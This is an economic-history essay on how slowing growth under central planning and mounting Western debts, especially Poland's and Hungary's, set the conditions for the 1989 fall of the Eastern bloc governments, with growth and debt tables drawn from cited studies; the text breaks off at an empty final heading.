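# Economic stagnation and hard-currency debt as preconditions of the Eastern bloc's collapse

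## The question and the economies behind it

Between June and December 1989, communist parties lost their monopoly on power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. These six states and their ally, the Soviet Union, formed the Eastern bloc. The six had run their economies by central planning since the late 1940s. Their growth had slowed since the 1970s, and several of them, above all Poland, Hungary and East Germany, owed large sums to Western lenders. Scholars have disagreed since the collapse about how much the slowdown and the debts contributed to it.

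The timing of the collapse is hard to explain. Chirot (1990), in *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?*, observed that specialists had known about the flaws of socialist planning, the corruption and the police methods for decades, yet almost all of them expected the system to last for decades more. Then four regimes fell within weeks of one another. Way (2008) writes that failure in one country made single-party governments elsewhere, which had looked secure, suddenly appear doomed. Kalyvas (1999), in *The Decay and Breakdown of Communist One-Party Systems*, distinguishes decay, which was slow and visible to everyone, from breakdown, which was sudden and predicted by nobody, and argues that most accounts written afterwards confuse the two. Decay can go on indefinitely. When he wrote, the one-party systems of China, Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea were all decaying, in his view, but none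 had broken down. China fits awkwardly on that list because its party had decayed while its economy was growing fast.

The countries that collapsed were not destitute either. Chirot points out that Hungary, and especially Czechoslovakia and East Germany, were failures only by the standard of the most advanced capitalist economies. East Germany had 200 cars for every 1,000 inhabitants. Any economic explanation therefore has to account for how a relative failure that people had lived with for years could bring down a government.

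### How the plan worked

In a market economy, factory owners decide what to make by looking at prices and at what customers will buy. In the Eastern bloc, the state decided. As the economist Marek Dabrowski describes in *Europe's 35-year journey*, central authorities set detailed production targets for each enterprise, allotted its inputs and chose its investments. They worked mainly in physical quantities. For steel, planners compared the tonnes that mills and foreign suppliers would provide with the tonnes that other industries would use, and adjusted the plan until the two matched. Money played a passive part, and a firm with money in its account but no allocation of steel could not simply buy some. Faudot, Marinova and Nenovsky (2022), in *Comecon Monetary Mechanisms*, describe money's role as accounting and control.

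Officials also fixed prices, which did more harm as time went on. Chirot argues that without prices that reflected scarcity, nobody could tell which firms were profitable or which methods of production were efficient. Managers advanced by raising output, keeping people in work and attracting investment. Because output was measured crudely, in gross terms, spare parts and services were neglected, and the lack of them then held up production elsewhere. Managers also had good reason to ask for more inputs than they needed and to promise less output than they could deliver. Dabrowski notes that the planners lacked the detailed information to check.

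The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. A machine factory that overspends in spring and receives a subsidy in autumn has no financial reason to order less the next year, and if most firms are in that position, their combined demand for materials has no limit. *The jockey, horse and racetrack revisited* (Grieveson, Holzner and Jovanović, 2024) summarises Kornai's view that the results were chronic shortage and little innovation.

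For a time the method worked, moving peasants into factories and concentrating investment in large plants that used technology engineers already understood well. Chirot calls the Soviet Union of the 1970s the world's most advanced late nineteenth-century economy, strong in steel and heavy chemicals but poorly suited to electronics, where small firms and rapid change mattered more. Planners who wanted newer technology had to look for it in the West, where suppliers did not accept zlotys or East German marks.

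### Comecon trade and the need for hard currency

Hard currency is money accepted in world trade, such as dollars or West German marks. The bloc's own currencies were not convertible, and each state held a monopoly on foreign trade. Planners first worked out what they needed to import to fill gaps in the national plan, then found exports to pay for it. Faudot and colleagues quote the economist Jozef Wilczynski, who saw exports in such a system as a sacrifice of domestic production. Firms that could sell almost anything at home had little incentive to make goods that Western buyers would choose.

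Most of the trade went to other communist states through Comecon, the Soviet-led trade organisation founded in 1949. Its members based their prices on the average world price over the preceding five years and settled accounts in "transferable roubles", a bookkeeping unit. According to *Eastern Europe in Retrospect* (2016), an article from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, a country could spend these roubles only on Comecon trade, with the partner from which it had earned them, and in the year under negotiation. If Hungary sold more to Czechoslovakia than it bought, the surplus was close to worthless, so each pair of countries tried to balance its trade. The members set up a common bank in 1964 to settle payments among all of them at once, but they continued to balance trade in pairs. Faudot and colleagues attribute this to national planning, because each plan had to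 balance on its own, whereas a multilateral system lets a country offset a deficit with one partner against a surplus with another.

Traders distinguished "hard" goods, such as fuel and raw materials, which would also sell in the West for dollars, from "soft" goods, such as machinery and household durables, which mostly would not. The bloc's main exchange was Soviet fuel for East European manufactures. The reference article *Council for Mutual Economic Assistance* describes this as a poor bargain for Moscow, which gave up oil it could have sold elsewhere and received shoddy, outdated equipment. The smaller countries got cheap energy as long as the price did not rise.

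Until 1975 the Soviet Union fixed its oil price to Comecon partners for five years at a time. It then switched to the average world price of the past five years, recalculated every year. If the world price jumped from $3 to $12 a barrel and stayed there, the Comecon price would rise by $1.80 a year under the new rule and reach $12 in the fifth year. The wiiw article presents this as a way to soften the shock. Grieveson and colleagues, writing at the same institute, call it a particularly grave policy mistake that triggered, or at least catalysed, the collapse. Both descriptions fit, depending on whether one compares the new price with the world price or with the old fixed price. The old rule would also have raised the price at the next five-yearly reset, but would then have held it fixed for five years.

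The bloc depended on hard currency to buy machinery, parts and materials, and grain. Planners hoped that modernising with new machinery would produce exports, but factories built around Western production lines kept needing Western components. Governments also needed grain because they had promised their citizens more meat, farmers needed fodder to produce it, and harvests varied with the weather. A 1981 wiiw study, which Grieveson and colleagues quote, attributes more than a third of Poland's $20 billion debt at the end of 1979 to grain bought in the West.

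### From the loans of the 1970s to December 1989

At the start of the 1970s all the Comecon countries began importing Western equipment on Western credit, expecting to repay the loans by exporting to the West. The oil shock of 1973–74, recession in the Western markets and the new Soviet price rule of 1975 followed. In 1979 oil prices rose again, and the American central bank raised interest rates sharply, which made existing debts much more expensive to service. In Poland, a rise in food prices in 1980 set off strikes that led to the creation of Solidarity, a trade union independent of the party. General Wojciech Jaruzelski's government imposed martial law in December 1981 and outlawed the union. The Comecon countries still had to pay their lenders, and Grieveson and colleagues cite an estimate that they turned a hard-currency current-account deficit of $10.5 billion in 1981 into a surplus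 of more than $4 billion in 1983, chiefly by cutting imports. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In 1986 the oil price fell by about half, when the Soviet Union was earning some 80% of its foreign exchange from energy.

Dabrowski's chronology of the collapse begins with Polish strikes in the summer of 1988, after which Jaruzelski agreed to negotiate with Solidarity. The talks ran from February to April 1989 and led to partly free elections on 4 June, which Solidarity won overwhelmingly. Tadeusz Mazowiecki's government, the first in the bloc not led by a communist, took office on 12 September. In Hungary, reformers inside the party accepted free elections that summer and opened the Austrian border to East Germans, who left in large numbers. The exodus and demonstrations in East Germany forced out its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the border crossings in Berlin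 opened on 9 November. Todor Zhivkov of Bulgaria resigned the following day. Czechoslovakia's peaceful revolution lasted from 17 to 28 November. Romania's rulers fought, and hundreds of people died before Nicolae Ceaușescu fell on 22 December.

### Measuring debt and naming causes

Gross debt is all that a country owes abroad. Net debt subtracts the country's own foreign deposits and claims. Preliminary estimates for 1986, which Grieveson and colleagues reproduce from a wiiw publication, put the gross debt of the Eastern countries, including the Soviet Union, at $113–118 billion and their net debt at $79–84 billion. They therefore held roughly $34 billion in foreign assets. Such assets matter in a crisis because a government with money on deposit can go on paying for a while after banks stop lending. Debt measured in dollars can also rise without new borrowing. In the same estimates, net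 debt had risen by $10–15 billion, but about two thirds of the increase came from the falling dollar, which raised the dollar value of debts owed in other currencies.

The debt-service ratio is the interest and repayments due in a year divided by that year's hard-currency export earnings. Exports sold for transferable roubles do not count, since no Western bank would accept that currency. Suppose a country owes $10 billion at 6% interest, must repay $1 billion of it this year, and earns $4 billion from exports to the West. Its payments for the year are $1.6 billion, a ratio of 40%. If the interest rate on its loans doubles, the payments rise to $2.2 billion and the ratio to 55%, even without new borrowing.

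"Performance legitimacy" means acceptance of a government because it delivers material results, not because of its ideology or elections. Kalyvas, drawing on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, describes an implicit social pact in which the rulers offered the prospect of material welfare and the population kept quiet in return. According to *Economies in Transition*, a teaching essay from RRCHNM, an American centre for digital history, one term of this pact was that basic goods might be scarce but would stay affordable. A rise in meat prices could therefore become a political event, as it did in Poland in 1980. The pact also tied legitimacy to debt. Chirot notes that Poland and Hungary came to spend some of their foreign loans on consumer goods simply to keep people content, and this worked until the loans came due.

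A precondition is a lasting condition that makes a regime more likely to fall when a shock comes, while a trigger is the particular event that starts the collapse. Scholars of revolution have long drawn this distinction. *On the Etiology of Internal Wars* (1965) urged scholars to study preconditions more than "precipitants", and the historian Lawrence Stone divided the causes of the English Revolution into preconditions from 1529 to 1629, precipitants in the following decade and triggers from 1640 to 1642. Przeworski's medical comparison, which Kalyvas repeats, is that most terminal cancer patients die of pneumonia. In Eastern Europe, a decade of debt and shortage may have been a precondition, and the opening of the Hungarian border a trigger.

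### Three claims about economic decline

People who blame the economy for the collapse of 1989 may be making quite different claims about what would have happened if the Eastern bloc's economies had stayed healthy through the 1970s and 1980s and everything else had been the same.

People who call stagnation and debt preconditions may mean that economic decline made collapse likely, in which case a healthy bloc would probably have survived. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found strong evidence that regime transitions of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. That finding is an average over many sorts of regime, so it leaves open how strong the link is for communist ones. The historian Stephen Kotkin goes much further. An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him as calling East Germany a Ponzi scheme, which pays old creditors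 with new creditors' money. The essay disputes his wider argument that the communist establishment brought down its own system. Grieveson and colleagues think these economies might have survived without a set of policy mistakes, including the borrowing of the 1970s and Gorbachev's failed reforms.

A more modest claim is that economic decline affected only the date or form of the collapse. On this view, an economically healthy bloc would also have fallen, perhaps in 2005 instead of 1989, or with more shooting. Kalyvas reports one version, in which economic trends only accelerated political processes that were already under way for other reasons. The historian Padraic Kenney, in an interview quoted in the RRCHNM essay, doubts that people who had queued for bad food for decades would suddenly demonstrate over it. His doubt concerns the crowds' motives, and debt could still have limited how governments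 could respond when the crowds appeared.

The remaining claim is that economic decline mattered only once Moscow stopped protecting the region's communist governments. Soviet troops had put down the East German rising of 1953, the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and the Prague Spring of 1968, and under the Brezhnev Doctrine they stood ready to do so again wherever communist rule was in danger. If this claim is right, the real bloc and one with healthy economies would have been equally safe until the late 1980s, and their fates would have differed only afterwards. Chirot comes close to this view, arguing that the slow degeneration of Poland, or of the whole region, would not have been enough without the Soviet crisis. He adds, however, that without the breakdown of authority in Poland the Soviets would have attempted reform while keeping their empire. Kalyvas, by contrast, reports wide agreement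 that Gorbachev's loosening of control was important but did not cause the breakdown, and that domestic factors prevailed.

Economics also affected Soviet protection. Dabrowski counts the Soviet Union's own payments and budget crises among the reasons it abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, since it needed to borrow abroad and could not do so while confronting its lenders. On his account, economic decline mattered both in the Soviet Union and in its indebted allies, whose governments it had guaranteed. Evidence about Polish or Hungarian debt bears only on the decline in the allied countries.

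## What the output figures show about the slowdown

The planned economies grew more slowly in the 1980s than in the 1960s by every available measure. Some sources' statistics show a gradual slowdown and others show a sudden halt around 1980, and the choice between them affects which causes look plausible.

### How economists measured growth

Communist governments published national income, or net material product. This measure covered the output of industry, farming, construction, transport and trade, valued at official prices, but left out most services. Western economists preferred gross domestic product (GDP), which includes them.

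Prices were harder to account for than coverage. To measure real growth, statisticians have to separate increases in output from increases in prices, which is hard when products change. A factory might make 1,000 radios at 100 marks each, then alter the casing, call the radio a new model and charge 110 marks. If the statisticians accept that the new model is 10% better, they record 10% growth, even though the factory still makes 1,000 radios. Economists use the term "hidden inflation" for price increases that are recorded as growth in this way.

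From 1983 East Germany's planners required new products to make up 30% of industry's range and allowed higher profit margins on them, so many firms declared trivial changes to be innovations. The statistical office kept no price statistics of its own and relied on what firms told it about quality. Cornelsen, of the West German research institute DIW, gives this account in one of the expert statements in *Meinungsäußerungen, Standpunkte und Einschätzungen zur Statistik und statistischen Ergebnissen aus der DDR* (Heske 2005). He concludes that the reported real growth rates were too high by an unknown amount.

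Outright invention of figures seems to have been rarer. According to Cornelsen, most Western specialists believed that the statistical office withheld awkward figures but did not falsify those it published. Statisticians who questioned East German firms after unification thought the output counts were largely correct, because officials had adjusted the plans to fit them. Heske also reprints their findings. During 1988, officials lowered the plan for the industrial ministries from 474.5 billion marks to 465.5 billion, which firms exceeded with 467.7 billion. The housing figures were an exception. The government had claimed nearly 2.8 million completed homes, but in 1990 the statistical office put the number built or modernised between 1975 and 1989 at about 1.7 million.

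The Research Project on National Income in East Central Europe, which published from New York, tried to avoid relying on official prices. Its economists took only physical quantities from official sources and weighted each sector by the cost of its labour and capital. The economic historian Angus Maddison adopted their results, and most later research uses them.

Some economists doubted that any such recalculation could work. At a conference recorded in the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Rückrechnungen gesamtwirtschaftlicher Daten für die ehemalige DDR* (1993), Siegfried Utzig of the German industry federation compared it to scoring the handball league by the rules of football, which would void every goal. He argued that planned prices reflected neither scarcity nor what buyers wanted, so totals based on them were meaningless, and that counting lathes was no way to tell whether they were as good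 as West German ones. Most participants nevertheless wanted the recalculations. Utzig's objection is strongest against comparisons of levels, such as East German against West German income. It matters less for growth within one country, where wrong weights distort the total only if sectors grow at different speeds.

### Growth by decade

Vonyó and Klein (2019), in *Why did socialist economies fail?*, compare official national income with Maddison's GDP figures for three countries. The rates below are annual averages in log per cent, which are close to ordinary percentages for rates this small. A dash marks a decade without a comparable figure.

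| Country | Measure | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | National income, official | 7.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Poland | GDP, Western estimate | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Hungary | National income, official | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Hungary | GDP, Western estimate | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Czechoslovakia | National income, official | 7.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Czechoslovakia | GDP, Western estimate | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
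| East Germany | National income by sector, official | – | – | slower than in the 1960s | slower again |
| Soviet Union | GDP, Western estimate | – | – | – | above 1.3 |

The East German entries come from Grieveson and colleagues, whose sector data for the country begin in 1960. They found no comparable GDP series for East Germany or the Soviet Union before 1980. The Soviet figure is an inference from Vonyó and Klein's ranking, which puts the Soviet Union first in Eastern Europe for growth after 1980 and Czechoslovakia second. The Soviet rate must therefore have exceeded Czechoslovakia's 1.3%.

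Poland's official growth rate drops from 5.3% to 1.0% in one step, while the Western estimates start much lower and decline more gradually. Polish officials reported growth 2.8 points above the Western estimate in the 1950s but only 0.4 points above it in the 1980s. Differences in coverage explain little of this change, because leaving out services would have raised Polish growth in the 1950s by only about 0.4 points, going by the sector shares that Vonyó and Klein report. Much of the apparent crash around 1980 therefore came from governments exaggerating growth less than before.

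### Labour, capital and the arithmetic of growth

The traditional explanation starts with the peasants who moved into factories, where they produced more than they had on the land. Once the supply of peasants ran low, planners could add machines but not people to work them, and each new machine added less output than the one before. Growth then had to fade unless innovation replaced extra labour and capital as its source.

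The movement out of farming stopped. Agriculture's share of Polish GDP fell from 49.5% in 1950 to 24.1% in 1980, then rose to 28.9% by 1989. Total hours worked in Poland grew by about 2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but in the 1980s they shrank by 1.6% a year in both Poland and Hungary. This was partly because birth rates had fallen from the late 1950s, and partly because governments had shortened the working week, extended maternity benefits and kept women's retirement age low. Those measures were popular, and an economy that grows more slowly because people work less is not failing in the usual sense.

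To judge how much each cause contributed, economists use growth accounting. Vonyó and Klein give capital a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6:

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and labour. It reflects better technology and organisation, but also any errors in the data.

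The choice of capital data can determine whether productivity appears to have risen or fallen. Polish officials reported that the capital stock grew by 6.4% a year in the 1980s, while employment fell by 0.3% and GDP rose by 0.6%. Capital and labour together should then have raised output by 2.4% a year, so productivity must have fallen by 1.8% a year. Such calculations support the familiar picture of an economy spending heavily on useless plant. Vonyó and Klein estimate that capital grew by only 1.1% a year and that hours worked fell by 1.6%. On those figures, inputs should have lowered output by about 0.5% a year, so productivity must have risen by about 1.1%.

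Vonyó and Klein rejected the official capital figures for several reasons. Suppliers inflated the prices of new machines, just as they did with consumer goods. Statisticians added items such as staff training to investment to make the national accounts balance. Hungarian firms also wrote off equipment at about 10% a year, which is implausibly fast for economies that ran machines long past their normal life. Vonyó and Klein suspect that the firms did this to claim more money for replacements.

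Vonyó and Klein therefore rebuilt the series. For the years up to the mid-1960s, they used the Research Project's estimates of investment, which are based on supplies of building materials and on machinery output adjusted for trade. For later years, they estimated investment in equipment by subtracting household and government consumption, defence, research and construction from national spending. They then calculated the capital stock for each year by adding new investment and deducting depreciation, at 6–7.5% a year for equipment and 2–2.5% for buildings.

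Their results allow a breakdown of the slowdown between the 1970s and the 1980s, here in percentage points of annual GDP growth:

| Country | Change in growth | From capital | From hours worked | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | −2.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Hungary | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Czechoslovakia | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

On this evidence, productivity growth hardly changed in Poland and Hungary, and growth slowed because the two countries added less capital and their people worked fewer hours. Vonyó and Klein emphasize capital, but the fall in hours mattered at least as much.

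The labour figures are uncertain because Vonyó and Klein inferred hours from the official working week and could check them against actual records only for Hungary. For Poland and Czechoslovakia, they also assumed that strikes reduced working hours by 5% in 1989. Spread over a decade, this lowers the annual growth of hours by about half a percentage point, which is the entire gap between the growth of employment and hours in Czechoslovakia in the 1980s. Without this assumption, productivity would account for roughly two thirds of Czechoslovakia's slowdown, while most of Poland's would still come from inputs. The assumption also makes it harder to tell whether economic decline caused the collapse, because it counts unrest in the year of the collapse as part of the decline.

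The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept investment high after 1980, and most studies find that its total factor productivity was falling by the late 1970s. The explanation that investment brought ever smaller returns fits the Soviet economy much better than it fits Poland or Hungary.

### Soft budgets and weak innovation

Kornai's soft budget constraint may explain why capital earned so little. A manager who loses nothing if a new plant runs at a loss will ask for every investment on offer. Firms asked for materials just as freely. Vonyó and Klein cite data showing that socialist industry used more material per unit of output than Western industry, and that the gap widened after the mid-1970s. But they argue that the ratios varied as much within each bloc as between the two, and that the consistent difference was in energy use. Energy was cheap inside Comecon until the late 1970s, so it had made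 sense to build factories that used a lot of it.

Soft budgets do not easily explain the timing of the slowdown, because firms also had them in the 1950s, when growth was fast. Grieveson and colleagues report a possible explanation from the work of Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Spagat: planning errors became more likely as economies grew more complex, so the same rules did more damage in 1980 than in 1955. Reform offers a rough test. From the late 1960s several governments let firms keep profits and gave managers more freedom, but went on covering losses. Hungary persisted with reform longer than its neighbours, but Grieveson and colleagues find that its economy did no better than theirs in the 1970s and 1980s, and perhaps worse. That result fits Kornai's view that partial reform left the central problem in place, but it would also fit the view that soft budgets were not the main problem.

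The best evidence on innovation comes from comparing Czechoslovak and British industry. In *When and why did eastern European economies begin to fail?*, Broadberry and Klein (2011) measured industrial output per worker in both countries from 1921 to 1991. Between the wars, the Czechoslovak level was around two thirds of the British one. Under planning it rose to about three quarters by the early 1960s, then declined, reaching around one third in the 1980s. Broadberry and Klein conclude that planning coped well enough with mass production but could not adapt to the flexible methods that followed.

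This decline is hard to reconcile with steady productivity growth. To fall from three quarters to one third of the British level in about 25 years, productivity in Czechoslovak industry had to grow roughly three percentage points a year more slowly than in British industry. Yet Vonyó and Klein (the same Klein) put growth in output per hour across the whole Czechoslovak economy at 2.1% a year in the 1970s and 1.1% in the 1980s. Either industry did much worse than the rest of the economy or the two studies' output data disagree. Their broad conclusions are easier to reconcile, because an economy can keep improving its methods and still fall behind one that improves faster, and a country that buys few new machines will be slow to adopt the technology built into them.

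### The fall in investment

Investment fell across much of the bloc in the 1980s, most of all in machinery. In Vonyó and Klein's series, Polish spending on equipment, at constant prices, peaked in 1975 and had dropped by 56% by 1989. In Hungary it fell by 42% between 1977 and 1984 and then recovered only slightly. Hungarian firms were no longer replacing worn-out equipment, and the country's stock of it shrank by about 7% between 1980 and 1989. Construction held up better because governments kept building housing and, in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, nuclear power stations.

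The wiiw data of November 2024 also show a slowdown. Grieveson and colleagues break official national income into private consumption, public consumption and accumulation, which is investment plus additions to stocks. The growth of accumulation slowed from decade to decade in every country they could examine. Between 1980 and 1988 accumulation shrank in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, but not in East Germany or Bulgaria, and East German construction output rose by almost 44%. Poland's total capital stock kept growing slowly even as accumulation shrank, because the reduced investment still exceeded the capital that wore out.

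This decline followed a boom that officials had exaggerated. Polish statistics implied that investment doubled between 1972 and 1975, whereas Vonyó and Klein put the increase at about 40%. They find that, except in the 1970s, the three countries invested a smaller share of GDP than Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and that the largest gaps in growth usually came when the gaps in investment were largest. In *War and socialism*, Vonyó (2016) had already estimated lower investment rates for the bloc and used them to reassess its growth against a panel of 24 European countries. These estimates do not fit the conventional account, in which planners invested enormously and got little in return.

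One result from Grieveson and colleagues, however, is that faster growth of the capital stock did not reliably go with faster growth of national income in their regressions for 1968–89. In one version, the relation was weakly negative. They suspect that governments invested in the wrong places. But if their capital series contains the overstatement that Vonyó and Klein found, a weak relation is to be expected even from well-chosen investments.

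Vonyó and Klein blame the fall in investment mainly on more expensive oil and credit, which pushed governments to cut imports, including Western machinery. Czechoslovakia, which had borrowed little, gives their argument some support. Its equipment spending almost halved between 1977 and 1984 but was back within 3% of its peak by 1989. This recovery also limits how much falling investment can explain about 1989, since the Czechoslovak government still fell within weeks of the others.

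### Whether the bloc stagnated

GDP in Czechoslovakia and Hungary grew by roughly 1% a year in the 1980s, so "stagnation" is an exaggeration for these countries if it means that output stopped growing. The Soviet Union grew somewhat faster. East Germany also grew slowly, though biases in its statistics make its exact rate uncertain.

Poland's output fell in 1979 for the first time since the war, growth was strongly negative at the start of the 1980s, and it turned positive again only in 1984, according to Grieveson and colleagues. The decade's average growth of 0.6% obscures both the slump and the recovery, and GDP per person was lower in 1989 than in 1980. However, Jaruzelski's government survived the worst of the slump and gave up power after several years of renewed growth.

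All these countries were falling behind the West by the 1980s, though not in every comparison or at every date. Hungary mostly grew faster than the United States and the world economy until the early 1980s, then lost ground when the West recovered and it did not. The bloc had been falling behind Southern Europe throughout the post-war period. The income gap was still not enormous. In 1989 the wiiw economists Fink and Havlik, quoted by Grieveson and colleagues, placed East Germany and Czechoslovakia near Italy and Spain, Hungary and the Soviet Union near Greece, and Poland near Portugal.

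"Stagnation" best describes what was available for people and firms to use. Vonyó and Klein find that the region's GDP kept rising, but domestic absorption, which is everything residents consume or invest at home, barely grew. Governments were importing less and exporting as much as they could to earn hard currency, so a Hungarian factory could raise its output every year without leaving any more for Hungarians to buy.

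## How the Western debts grew, and what they cost Poland and Hungary

Poland and Hungary needed every dollar they could earn in the 1980s to service debts from the 1970s. The six East European countries together owed Western lenders about $6 billion at the end of 1971 and $47 billion at the end of 1978. They did most of their borrowing while credit was cheap, but the largest payments fell due after it had become expensive.

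### Why governments borrowed and banks lent

Edward Gierek became leader of the Polish party in December 1970, after riots over food prices in the Baltic ports had brought down his predecessor. He wanted to build modern industry and raise living standards at the same time, and Western loans seemed to make both possible. Milanović, in *How China escaped, and Eastern Europe was felled by, the Volcker shock*, describes the reasoning, which reformers in Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia shared. A country would borrow in the West to build factories that either exported to the West or made goods it had imported, and the hard currency they earned or saved would be enough to repay the loans.

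Governments could have invited Western companies to invest instead. Milanović explains that they preferred loans because they could spend borrowed money as they liked, including on poorer regions or consumer goods, whereas an investor would choose the project. But loans left the borrower with all the risk. If a factory failed, a foreign shareholder would lose money along with the state, while a bank would still expect its payments. Tyson (1986), in *The debt crisis and adjustment responses in Eastern Europe*, finds that loans at variable interest rates turned out to threaten governments' independence more than the foreign investment many of them had distrusted for that reason.

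After the oil price rise of 1973–74, oil exporters deposited large sums in Western banks, which needed borrowers. Western governments wanted orders for their engineering firms, so they guaranteed export loans and often subsidised the interest. According to Tyson, West European banks found the East European states especially attractive customers and kept expanding their lending after American banks began to lose interest in the mid-1970s.

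Few of these lenders can have known how much their customers owed in total, because the East European governments treated their hard-currency accounts as state secrets. The CIA's *Estimating East European Debt* (1980) records that before 1979 only Romania and Hungary had released any information about them, Romania in confidence and Hungary to support its borrowing. Poland published extensive figures early in 1979, when it desperately needed another loan.

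### What each country owed

The CIA therefore estimated the debts from the lenders' side. Its analysts combined statistics on bank lending with Western governments' reports of the export credits they had guaranteed, then made a deduction for loans that appeared in both. They put the margin of error at roughly 10%, so Poland's gross debt at the end of 1978 was probably between $16 billion and $20 billion. The table gives year-end debts in billions of dollars. The last two columns are percentages of exports to non-communist countries.

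| Country | Gross debt, 1971 | Gross debt, 1978 | Net debt, 1978 | Gross debt as % of exports, 1978 | Debt-service ratio, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 324 | 79 |
| East Germany | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 247 | 51 |
| Hungary | 1.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 295 | 36 |
| Romania | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 120 | 20 |
| Bulgaria | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 271 | 46 |
| Czechoslovakia | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 104 | 20 |

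Bulgaria owed little in absolute terms, but it also exported little to the West, so its debt was nearly as large relative to exports as Hungary's, and its debt-service ratio was higher. Poland stood out on every measure. Its deposits in Western banks were only about $0.9 billion, enough to cover its interest and repayments for ten or eleven weeks at the 1978 rate. East Germany's deposits would have covered about nine months.

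*The Crisis Erupts*, a chapter in the International Monetary Fund's official history, puts Poland's gross debt at more than $25 billion by the end of 1980, Hungary's debt at over $10 billion in early 1982, and Romania's at about $9.5 billion in 1981. At the end of the decade Poland owed roughly $40 billion, a round figure in common use at the time. Hungary owed $21 billion when its regime changed, according to *Variations on Crisis Management*, an article in the Hungarian journal *Civic Review*. Both sums are best read as gross debt. Romania had repaid its loans by then, and the true size of East Germany's debt was still secret.

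### Why the exports fell short

Polish and Hungarian exports to the West grew in the 1970s, but the two countries' debts grew much faster. By the CIA's estimates, Poland's exports tripled in dollar value between 1972 and 1978, helped by inflation, and Hungary's rose two and a half times. Over the same six years, Polish debt grew more than elevenfold and Hungarian debt more than fivefold.

Hungary's debts were hard to repay partly because its investment projects took so long to finish. Giday (2020), in *Double Deficit in Hungary in the 1970's and 1980's*, reports that the average project took four to five years, and that large public projects often took six to eight. Western loans for machinery typically ran for five to seven years, so the state could have to repay much of the money spent on a factory when it was still unfinished or only just starting production.

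Once the factories were running, many of their products did not sell in the West. Grieveson and colleagues blame outdated technology, poor quality, restrictive trade policies and a lack of business contacts. By their figures, only Hungary earned more than 20% of its GDP from exports for convertible currency. Most of the other countries had debts of about 20% of GDP or less in the 1980s, which would not have been alarming for a country that could sell its output anywhere. Devaluation did not help either. In their simple regression covering 1960–90, these exports did not respond measurably to the exchange rate but rose and fell strongly with Western income.

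Trade inside Comecon also used up hard currency. Giday reports that materials and parts bought for convertible currency made up 15–17% of the value of Hungary's exports to other members. For every $100 million of machinery it sold them, Hungary therefore spent about $16 million in the West and received only transferable roubles in return. Hungary also sold to developing countries on credit, so it had to borrow from Western banks while it waited for those customers to pay.

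Much of the borrowing paid for current needs rather than export factories. The CIA attributes a large part of the growth in bank debt to higher raw material prices, disappointing exports and exceptionally large grain imports. Government-backed export credits could not cover such costs because each credit was tied to a particular purchase, usually machinery. Bank loans could cover them, but they carried higher interest and fell due sooner. Commercial debt rose from nearly 60% of the total in 1971 to more than 80% by 1978. Some government-backed credit also paid for current needs, as when Poland drew heavily on Austrian credit lines after 1976 to buy steel, chemicals and consumer goods.

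Milanović thinks the return on the investments was lower than the interest on the loans and may have been negative. He does not measure the return, but debt grew faster than exports, which supports his view.

### Oil, recession and interest rates

These weaknesses made the borrowers vulnerable to changes in the world economy, which affected them in different ways.

Tyson reports that under the five-year averaging rule of 1975, Soviet oil was still about 25% cheaper inside Comecon than on the world market in 1982, and that its price caught up only in 1983, when the world price was falling. For most of the period, the allies therefore bought oil at a shrinking discount. In 1981 and 1982, a given quantity of their exports bought about 7% less in Soviet goods each year. The manufactured goods they exchanged for oil contained Western parts, so more expensive Soviet oil also added to their dollar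 debt. The Soviet Union also limited its energy deliveries. According to a 1981 study quoted by Grieveson and colleagues, these limits did more harm than the price.

Moscow softened the effect by letting its allies run trade deficits with it. The CIA notes that from 1974 the Soviet Union had large surpluses with every East European country except Romania, in effect lending them part of the cost of their fuel.

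Gierek's investment programme explains Poland's borrowing between 1972 and 1976 much better than the oil price does. Polish debt grew by more than 60% a year in that period, even though Poland was a net exporter of energy in the mid-1970s. Tyson also finds that Poland's terms of trade, the prices of its exports relative to those of its imports, improved between 1974 and 1976.

An outside shock hurt Hungary's economy, and the government's response made the damage worse. Giday calculates that the price changes of 1974 worsened the terms of trade with the West by 20% and added $300 million a year to the import bill. The government kept domestic prices unchanged and spent 40 billion forints on import subsidies that year alone. Hungarian firms therefore had little reason to use less of the materials that had become expensive. In 1977 and 1978 the government allowed another investment boom, which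 it financed with large loans from Western banks.

Western recession then reduced demand for the bloc's exports. According to the IMF, growth in the industrial countries fell from an average of 3% a year in 1973–80 to 0.5% in 1981–82. Grieveson and colleagues doubt that this contributed much to the end of communism, partly because the bloc sold more to other socialist countries than to the West. But only hard-currency sales earned money to service the debts, and their own regression suggests that these sales were the most sensitive to a Western slump. The European Common Market was also restricting imports of food, one of the few things Hungary could sell there.

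The rise in interest rates did the most immediate damage. Grieveson and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Schmidt, who found that the socialist countries could borrow at about 6% a year during the 1970s but were paying 19% by 1981. Much of their debt was short-term, so within months they had to replace old loans with new ones at the higher rate. The 19% rate was close to a peak, and it did not apply to all their debt because government-backed export credits usually had fixed rates. Rates had also begun to rise before the end of the 1970s, and the CIA estimated that Poland was already paying an average of about 9% in 1978.

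### How much a debtor has to earn

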